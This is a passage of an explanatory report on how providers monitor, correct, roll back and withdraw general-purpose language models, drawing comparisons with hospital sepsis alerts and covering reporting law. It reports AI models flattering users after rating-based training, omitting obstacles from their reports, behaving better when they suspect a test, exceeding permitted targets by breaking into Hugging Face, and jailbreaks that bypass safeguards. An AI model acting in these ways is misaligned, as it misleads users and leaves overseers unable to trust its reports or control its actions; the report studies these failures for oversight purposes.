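| 4 March | The default amount of reasoning fell from high to medium | Users who kept the default | Slightly lower quality, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
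| 26 March | A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Nothing |
| 16 April | A new instruction limited the length of answers | Users of three models | Nothing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop |

The second change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that someone had left and come back to, so a test that ran straight through would miss it. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, also hid the bug from the people looking for it. After that, Anthropic decided that more of its staff should use exactly the same version as the public.

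InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that none of these changes affected the model itself or the interface that other companies' software uses to call it. Anthropic would not have found the faults by replaying tasks through that interface. A provider therefore has to test each product as its users receive it, including its default settings and the way it handles long or interrupted sessions.

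The length limit was different because the right test could detect its effect, but the first set of tests didn't include it. Even a suitable test can miss a 3% loss. If that means three percentage points, the drop is only 2.2 standard errors on 500 tasks in the earlier example, and less when the provider compares two equally noisy runs.

In both episodes, users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. The company credits the 2026 repairs to people who sent feedback or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce. Programmers are unusually good at spotting such faults because they can run the code the model writes and see whether it works. In most other uses, a person who receives a wrong answer has no comparable way to check it.

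### Grading samples of real conversations

Replayed tasks cover only problems that somebody thought of in advance. To find others, a provider can grade the answers in a random sample of real conversations. People can't read enough of them, so providers often use another language model as the grader. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants were unsure how to combine human reviewers with automated ones.

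An automated grader makes mistakes, and when serious errors are rare, most of the answers it flags may be fine. Suppose 2% of 10,000 sampled answers are seriously wrong, and the grader catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the good answers. It then flags 180 bad answers and 490 good ones, so only 27% of its flags are correct, and the apparent error rate is 6.7% rather than 2%. Sepsis alerts have the same problem because most of the patients being monitored don't have sepsis.

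If the provider knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the total:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (sensitivity − false-flag rate).

Here, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is right. But the correction is accurate only if the figures that go into it are accurate. If an update changes the model's writing style and the grader starts flagging 6% of good answers instead of 5%, the corrected error rate rises from 2% to about 3.2%. The provider would think errors had increased by more than half, even though the model was as accurate as before.

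People therefore have to check the grader after every update, which takes a lot of reading. If they read 500 good answers and find that the grader has flagged 5% of them, that figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points. This uncertainty alone means the corrected estimate could be anywhere from about zero to 4%. Automated grading is more useful for finding examples for people to read, or for detecting a large change, than for measuring a low error rate.

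A grader can also make the same mistakes as the model and so miss them, especially if both come from the same developer. The five-model check on brain scans had this weakness too.

Privacy also limits sampling. Providers can reduce the risk by having software summarise conversations in groups, so that staff see only general patterns. Rao and colleagues cite a paper on one such tool, Clio, that describes a trade-off between privacy and detail. Larger groups protect individuals better but are more likely to hide a fault that affects 1% of traffic. Removing names may not be enough to protect people, since the times and details of their activity can still identify them.

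### Refusals, corrections and complaints

A provider can count how often the model refuses a request, and how often people reword their question, ask for another answer or point out a mistake. These counts need no labels and are available within minutes, sooner than grades. A jump in refusals straight after an update is a strong sign of a fault, much as a surge in alerts was at Michigan. A gradual rise in refusals is harder to interpret because people may be asking for more things that the model should refuse.

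User corrections show only the errors that users notice. If an update made the model's false statements more convincing, users would correct it less often, and the lower count would look like an improvement.

Complaints have the same gap, and their number also depends on how many people use the product. If complaints double while use triples, the complaint rate has fallen by a third. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in reports of crashes involving self-driving cars. A company whose cars drive more miles can have more crashes to report, even if its cars are safer. Companies also differ in what they can record. Lin and colleagues conclude that incident reports are useful for finding failures but can't by themselves show which system is safer.

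Hospitals have less reason than software companies to rely on complaints. Duke University's *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) notes that patients and their families are often the first to detect safety problems, but existing reporting systems have trouble detecting those caused by AI. A patient who gets a plausible but wrong summary of a test result may have no reason to complain. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) also doubts that complaints and reports of serious harm are enough for generative AI.

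### OpenAI's over-agreeable update

Ratings are misleading as well as incomplete if users prefer bad answers. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says that it endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

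OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. The company called this an early assessment, and it did not report a test that removed only the ratings.

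Before OpenAI released the update to everyone, its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, did not name the problem, although some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new version while the rest kept the old one, and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company released the update because of these favourable reactions, and later said this had been the wrong decision.

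The A/B test compared similar people with and without the change, as a hospital does with a held-out group, but it could not have been an independent check. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in the test. Fybish and Susnjak's review of feedback effects covers this kind of loop, in which a model's earlier outputs shape the data that developers later use to train or validate it. Similarly, the Epic sepsis model looked accurate when its scores reflected what doctors had already decided.

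OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, two days after it completed the release, from user feedback and its own monitoring of early use. Anthropic took weeks to trace the faults in Claude. OpenAI was probably faster because its update changed the model's manner for everyone at once, while each Claude fault affected part of the traffic and produced different symptoms.

The episode suggests keeping at least one measure out of training. If a provider rewards a model for good ratings, it should judge the model by something else, such as whether it contradicts users who state something false. The episode also suggests taking a tester's unease seriously even when the numbers look good, since only the testers sensed a problem before the release.

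### Outcomes from hospitals and other deployers

When a model's provider has no outcome labels, the best substitute is often outcome data that someone else holds. A hospital that uses a language model to draft discharge summaries can see how much doctors change each draft and whether the patient comes back, but the model's provider usually can't. Rao and colleagues cite research on the transparency of AI developers, which found that developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and reports it to them. Contracts and privacy law may prevent the deployer from sharing this information.

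*A global log for medical AI* (2025) notes that no widely adopted standard exists for recording each use of AI in clinical care, and proposes one called MedLog. Health systems could link each record to what happened to the patient. With such a log, hospitals using the same model could combine their results, and an investigator could find every patient a faulty version had affected.

Even a complete log would have limits. If doctors corrected a model's drafts before the mistakes reached patients, the outcomes would look good however bad the drafts were, so the log would also need to include the original drafts. The hospitals most able to contribute would probably be large ones with technical staff, and their results might not apply elsewhere. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* suggests that developers watch for drift and unstable software while the organisations that adopt a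 tool check its effect on safety and clinical work.

Stanford Health Care's monitoring framework shows how a deployer can monitor generative AI. Keyes and colleagues apply the same three headings to generative AI as to conventional models: system integrity, performance and impact. According to OwnYourAI, the performance measures differ. Plans for generative tools track user feedback, scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and breaches of guardrails (limits on what a tool may produce) instead of AUC and sensitivity. The plans also allow for changes in the prompts people write. Stanford has monitoring plans for 12 tools, counting both generative and conventional ones.

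One of the 12 uses a language model to screen inpatients for hospice care. The task is narrow even though the model is general, and the hospital knows which patients it screened. If clinicians review the patients the model selects, the hospital can use their decisions as outcome labels and calculate the share of correct selections, as it would for a sepsis alert. To measure missed cases, it would also have to check some patients the model didn't select, as with the artery tool.

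ChatEHR, another Stanford system, is harder to monitor. It lets staff ask questions about a patient's record from within Epic's software, according to Stanford HAI's *How to Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform*. Staff can ask almost anything, so no single outcome shows whether the answers were right. *Lessons from deploying the ChatEHR system at Stanford Medicine* reports that benchmarks were not enough to monitor conversations led by clinicians, and that monitoring them requires new methods. A benchmark can show whether the model finds a drug allergy in a test record, but not whether doctors ask about allergies or check the answer.

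Limiting a general-purpose model to one task and recording what happens afterwards gives a deployer much of what makes a sepsis score easy to monitor. The more freedom the deployer gives users, the more it has to rely on samples, feedback and replayed tasks.

### Models that suspect they are being tested

A sepsis tool gives a real patient and a test case with the same data the same score, but a language model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The newest models often recognise tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

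A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's attempt to find out how often it does. In 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Another model made these judgements, and it may have made errors. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

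*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured one such effect in a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. Given a task designed to tempt it into an improper shortcut, the model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from one artificial task and an unusually obvious hint. But if a provider's tests were as easy to recognise as this one, they would underestimate the rate of shortcuts by a factor of almost five.

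This weakens replayed tasks more than the other substitutes. A broken server degrades answers whether or not the model detects a test, so replays can still find faults like those of August 2025. They are less reliable for finding behaviour the model can control, such as taking shortcuts or hiding a failure. Providers can make replays harder to recognise by building them from real requests, with realistic files and tool responses, but a model may still detect small inconsistencies.

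Evidence from real use is therefore becoming more valuable. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also monitors its models while its own staff use them, and uses other AI agents to look for misbehaviour. The Claude Code faults show one limit of monitoring staff use, since staff may use a product differently from the public, or even use a different version.

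Monitoring real use has also become harder. AISI explains that developers commonly have one AI model check another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties this method depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

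A provider can at least check whether its tests still represent real use by measuring the same behaviour in both. It could take 100 test tasks and 100 similar tasks from real work, and have people count the tasks in each set where the model took an improper shortcut. If the rates were 7% in the tests and 34% in real work, the gap would be five times its standard error, and the provider would know not to rely on the test results for that behaviour.

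## Correcting and withdrawing a released general-purpose model

A provider that finds a fault in a general-purpose model can adjust the model, go back to an earlier version, restrict its use or withdraw it, much as a hospital can with a faulty risk score. The provider can act faster than most hospitals, because a change on its own servers reaches every user at once. But the same model serves thousands of uses, so fixing it for one can make it worse for others.

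| Hospital remedy | Nearest equivalent | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Move the alert threshold | Make a filter stricter or looser | Users can reword a request to get past it |
| Recalibrate | Change the model's written instructions | An instruction can affect any answer |
| Refit or rebuild | Train the model further | Training on one task can change behaviour on others |
| Pause, with a manual score as fallback | Return to an earlier version | The earlier version has faults of its own |
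| Narrow the intended use | Restrict topics or users | The provider often can't check who is asking, or why |
| Retire | Shut the version down | Downloaded copies keep running |

### Changing the instructions

Most products built on a language model send it instructions that the user doesn't see. A provider can rewrite these within hours, without retraining the model. OpenAI did this for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. An agent might, for example, fail to mention that a file it needed was missing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions that the company added to Codex, its programming agent, substantially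 reduce these omissions.

This resembles recalibration, because the model stays the same and the correction is a separate layer. Like one hospital's recalibration, it applies only where it was made. A company that runs GPT-6.2 Astra in its own software, with its own instructions, has no such correction unless it writes one.

The side effects of a new sentence in a language model's instructions are much harder to predict, though. It can affect unrelated tasks, whereas recalibration cannot change the ranking of patients. Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude's answers, for instance, also made the model slightly worse at programming. An instruction to report obstacles could fill reports with trivial ones, so a fair test would count needless warnings as well as omissions.

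Instructions that worked with the old version can also work poorly with a new one. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that the new model writes more concisely by default, and that OpenAI suggests customers revisit prompts asking it to be concise. A prompt that corrected the old version's wordiness could make the new version's answers too short, much as an old alert threshold can be unsuitable for a refitted risk model.

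### Filtering requests to Claude Fable 5

A provider can also leave the model unchanged and filter the requests it receives. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests instead, and the user sees a notice. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, which Anthropic offered to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

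Like a sepsis alert, a filter has a threshold, and Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's biology filter to block too much. At launch it blocked almost all biology requests, including everyday health questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

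In August the company rewrote the rules defining what the filter should block, used them to produce new training data, and retrained the filter. This was closer to refitting than to moving a threshold, because the aim was to separate harmless requests from dangerous ones more accurately. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model.

That figure measures only how many requests the filter blocks, and it could stay almost the same even if the filter missed many more dangerous ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are dangerous, and the filter blocks 99% of those and 5% of the rest. It blocks 990 dangerous requests and 49,950 harmless ones. An update that still caught all 990 and cut total blocks by 85% would leave about 7,640 blocks. If the update missed 90 of those dangerous requests and blocked the same number of harmless ones, the total would be about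 7,550, and the reduction would still round to 85%. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter still generally catches dangerous requests, but it gives no miss rate.

Users can report a wrongly blocked request only if they know the filter acted. Anthropic at first hid its restrictions on requests about developing advanced language models. Willison quotes the company's reasoning that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic then called hiding the restrictions "the wrong tradeoff" and made them visible too.

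### Pausing a model and rolling it back

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone three days after launch. The US government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

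Pausing a sepsis alert removes one kind of warning, whereas this pause stopped every use of Fable 5 over a suspected fault in one field, so the harm from pausing was much larger relative to the harm from the fault. Anthropic also reports that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the suspension did little to hinder attackers. Anthropic was a party to the dispute, but it says that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were very strong.

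The fix was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, one of the model's main uses. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which was among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Rerouting them therefore achieves little in this case unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop them.

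Rolling back to an earlier version interrupts users less than a full pause does. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o over-agreeable, OpenAI first changed the model's instructions to limit the damage and then restored the previous version. OpenAI said the rollback took about a day. A rollback works if the fault came with the update and the provider has kept the old version, but it also removes any improvements the update made.

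Correcting or withdrawing a model does not undo what the faulty version has already done. An agent may have sent emails or changed code, and a patient may have followed bad advice. Finding the people affected requires records, as it did when American transplant centres corrected waiting times. For business customers, Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, mainly to detect attacks, and then deletes almost all of it. If a provider with the same rule discovered a fault after two months, it could trace few of the affected answers.

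### Retesting after every update

Further training is the remedy with the least predictable side effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to coding. This shows that training on one task can damage a model's behavior on unrelated ones. It doesn't show how often ordinary updates go wrong, because the training data were deliberately bad.

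Milder regressions occur in normal releases. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found the GPT-6.2 models less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. In response, the company adjusted what the models refuse, which Mowshowitz thinks partly fixed the problem. That adjustment also needs testing, since a stricter model may refuse more harmless requests.

A broad retest takes a lot of work and still misses small losses. Suppose a provider divides its model's uses into 200 groups and runs 500 tasks from each group on both the old and new versions, a total of 200,000 runs. If the success rate is 90%, the standard error of the difference within a group is

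√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, about ten groups would raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, the provider would have to ignore drops smaller than about 3.5 standard errors, or 6.6 points. It would therefore usually miss a three-point loss in a single group.

Providers can also keep a test for every fault they have found. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes retesting that model with jailbreaks from earlier rounds. The company also built a test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task to see whether it goes beyond its permitted target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used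 in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the behaviour in that kind of test, but weaker evidence about real work, because newer models often recognise tests.

### Staged release and held-out users

OpenAI ran a simulation close to a silent run, using more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But staff may use an agent differently from the public, and the number of flags depends on how well the monitor detects misbehaviour, so a new model that was better at hiding it would also receive fewer flags.

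Silent runs are harder for agents than for risk scores because an agent acts as it works, while a score has no effect until somebody reads it. If a provider ran the old and new versions on the same live request, both might send the same email or make the same purchase. The provider therefore has to simulate the tools, and any error in the simulation can change what the model does next.

The next step is a staged release, in which a few users get the new version first. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September 2026 and planned to give it to all paying ChatGPT users within days. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company had delayed the model earlier in the year because it could carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's staged release took longer. The company gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April and released a model of the same class to the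 public in June, once it considered its safeguards strong enough.

Unlike a silent run, a staged release exposes people to the faults it is meant to find, but it also shows how they respond. It can reveal common failures quickly, but the first stage involves too little use to reveal rare ones reliably. If a serious failure occurs once in a million sessions, 10,000 early sessions have a 1% chance of including one. With 100 million sessions a day after full release, it would happen about 100 times a day. The organisations selected for the first stage may also have skilled staff who work around problems, so their results are weak evidence of how the model would perform for a teenager asking for medical advice.

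To separate the effect of an update from other changes, a provider needs to keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old version. Detecting a rise in the complaint rate from 1.0% to 1.1%, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 163,000 users in each group. No single hospital has that many patients at risk of sepsis, but the provider of a popular chatbot could enroll that many users in minutes. Withholding the update is also usually less of an ethical problem than it would be in a hospital, because users still get a working model. The exception is when the old version has a dangerous fault that the new one fixes.

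The provider still seldom learns whether an answer was right, and comparing versions by user approval can mislead, as it did at OpenAI in April 2025. A deployer can measure accuracy better on a narrow task. For example, a hospital could randomly assign discharge summaries to two versions for drafting, hide from doctors which version wrote each draft, and count the errors the doctors correct in each version's drafts.

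Some effects also take longer to appear than a provider is likely to wait. If a chatbot gradually makes people more dependent on it, a one-week comparison will miss this, and the comparison ends when the provider moves everyone to the new version.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these customers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*.

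OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and removed it 15 days later, on 13 February. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using it in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. It also remained available at that time through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call a model.

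OpenAI supported the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o. Based on the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in spring 2025, that would be half a million people. The share was low partly because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how some people tried to recreate the model before it disappeared.

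Unlike the hospital staff, who complained about alerts that stayed on, these users complained about losing a tool they liked. Withdrawal was a real loss for them, but their attachment isn't evidence that the model was good for them, since people had also rated the flattering version of the same model favourably. A provider that let popularity decide would find it hardest to withdraw the models people had come to depend on most.

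Replacements don't last long either. OpenAI had said users could now switch because of improvements in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT less than four weeks after GPT-4o. A careful deployer has to test its product again with every such change. A hospital that wanted to repeat the five-week silent run Stanford gave its blood-test models could not do so in fifteen days.

OpenAI says it will announce API retirements in advance but sets no minimum period in its retirement notice. Anthropic has promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. In November 2025 it also committed to keeping the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of all such models for as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights doesn't give users access, but it would let an investigator reproduce a retired model's behaviour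 if the company had also kept the instructions and filters that went with it.

### Weights that anyone can download

All of these remedies require the provider to control the servers. If it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines, where the provider cannot update it or switch it off. Limiting who first receives the weights offers only weak protection. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly.

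Anyone who has a copy of the model can also choose not to adopt a correction. A filter like Fable 5's runs outside the model, so a user can leave it out. Further training can remove refusals that the developer trained into the weights. Some of Epic's customers kept its first sepsis model after the second came out, but Epic knows who they are and can contact them. The developer of a downloadable model may not know who has it, and people misusing it have the least reason to install a safer version.

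The developer can still stop distributing the faulty version, publish a corrected one, warn users of the old one and ask model-sharing sites to remove copies. Cloud companies that run the model for others can replace it, which may protect most ordinary users. None of this stops a determined attacker from using a private copy, so the developer should be as cautious about publishing the model as about any irreversible step. Testing before release has to find the faults that the developer could otherwise catch through monitoring and fix by rollback.

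Publishing weights also has an advantage for maintenance. A hospital that holds its own copy can keep the same version for years, test it thoroughly and decide when to change it. The developer can't take the model away at 15 days' notice, and the hospital can rerun old cases after an incident. But the hospital also takes on all the work of finding and fixing faults.

Restricting a model also achieves less when people can download other capable models. Kimi K2.7 was among the models that reproduced the exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests, and its developer, Moonshot, publishes the weights of many of its models. Suspending Fable 5 had no effect on those models.

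### Reporting duties in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act places the broadest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents and possible corrections to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice from July 2025, which providers may sign to show that they comply, adds monitoring after release, for example through user feedback and access for outside evaluators. It also sets deadlines for the first report on a serious incident, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

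| Serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall order would work well for a model on the provider's servers, but it could not retrieve copies of downloadable weights, only stop their official distribution.

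Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Act defines these incidents narrowly, as death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls. Deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

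Whether the Hugging Face break-in would count depends on such definitions. It injured nobody, so in California it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. It fits more easily into the European code's category of cybersecurity breaches, if the duty covers models still being tested.

Medical device manufacturers must also report dangerous malfunctions that hurt nobody, but neither set of AI rules has a general duty of that kind. The three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 would probably not have been reportable under either set unless someone could link them to serious harm. The AI rules also don't require deployers to report, whereas American hospitals must report when a medical device contributes to a death. A hospital is far more likely than the AI provider to learn that a patient was injured.

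One objection to copying the medical system is that "malfunction" has no clear meaning for a general-purpose model. A sepsis alert has a stated function, while a language model makes some mistakes even when it works as its developer expects. If a model gave a billion answers a day and one in a million contained an error that could seriously injure someone, its provider would have to file 1,000 reports a day under a malfunction rule. Cause is also harder to establish when the user wrote the prompt, another company wrote the instructions and a doctor approved the result. Public reports of jailbreaks could help attackers. Providers might also look less hard for faults if finding more meant filing more reports.

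Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for ranking jailbreaks by severity. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the jailbreak behind the June suspension would have scored low on the first measure. A shared scale would give governments a basis for deciding when to act, but the companies drafting it have an interest in low scores, so someone independent would need to check the scores.

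A narrower duty would avoid most of these objections. Providers would have to report whenever they rolled back, restricted or withdrew a released version because of a fault, and say how many people it affected. American medical device makers already report corrections they make to reduce a health risk. Providers would not have to prove that the fault injured anyone or report each wrong answer, and they could tell only the regulator any details that might help attackers. The rule would still miss undiscovered faults, and a provider could avoid reporting a known fault by leaving it in place. It would therefore work only if providers also had to monitor their models and regulators could inspect the results.
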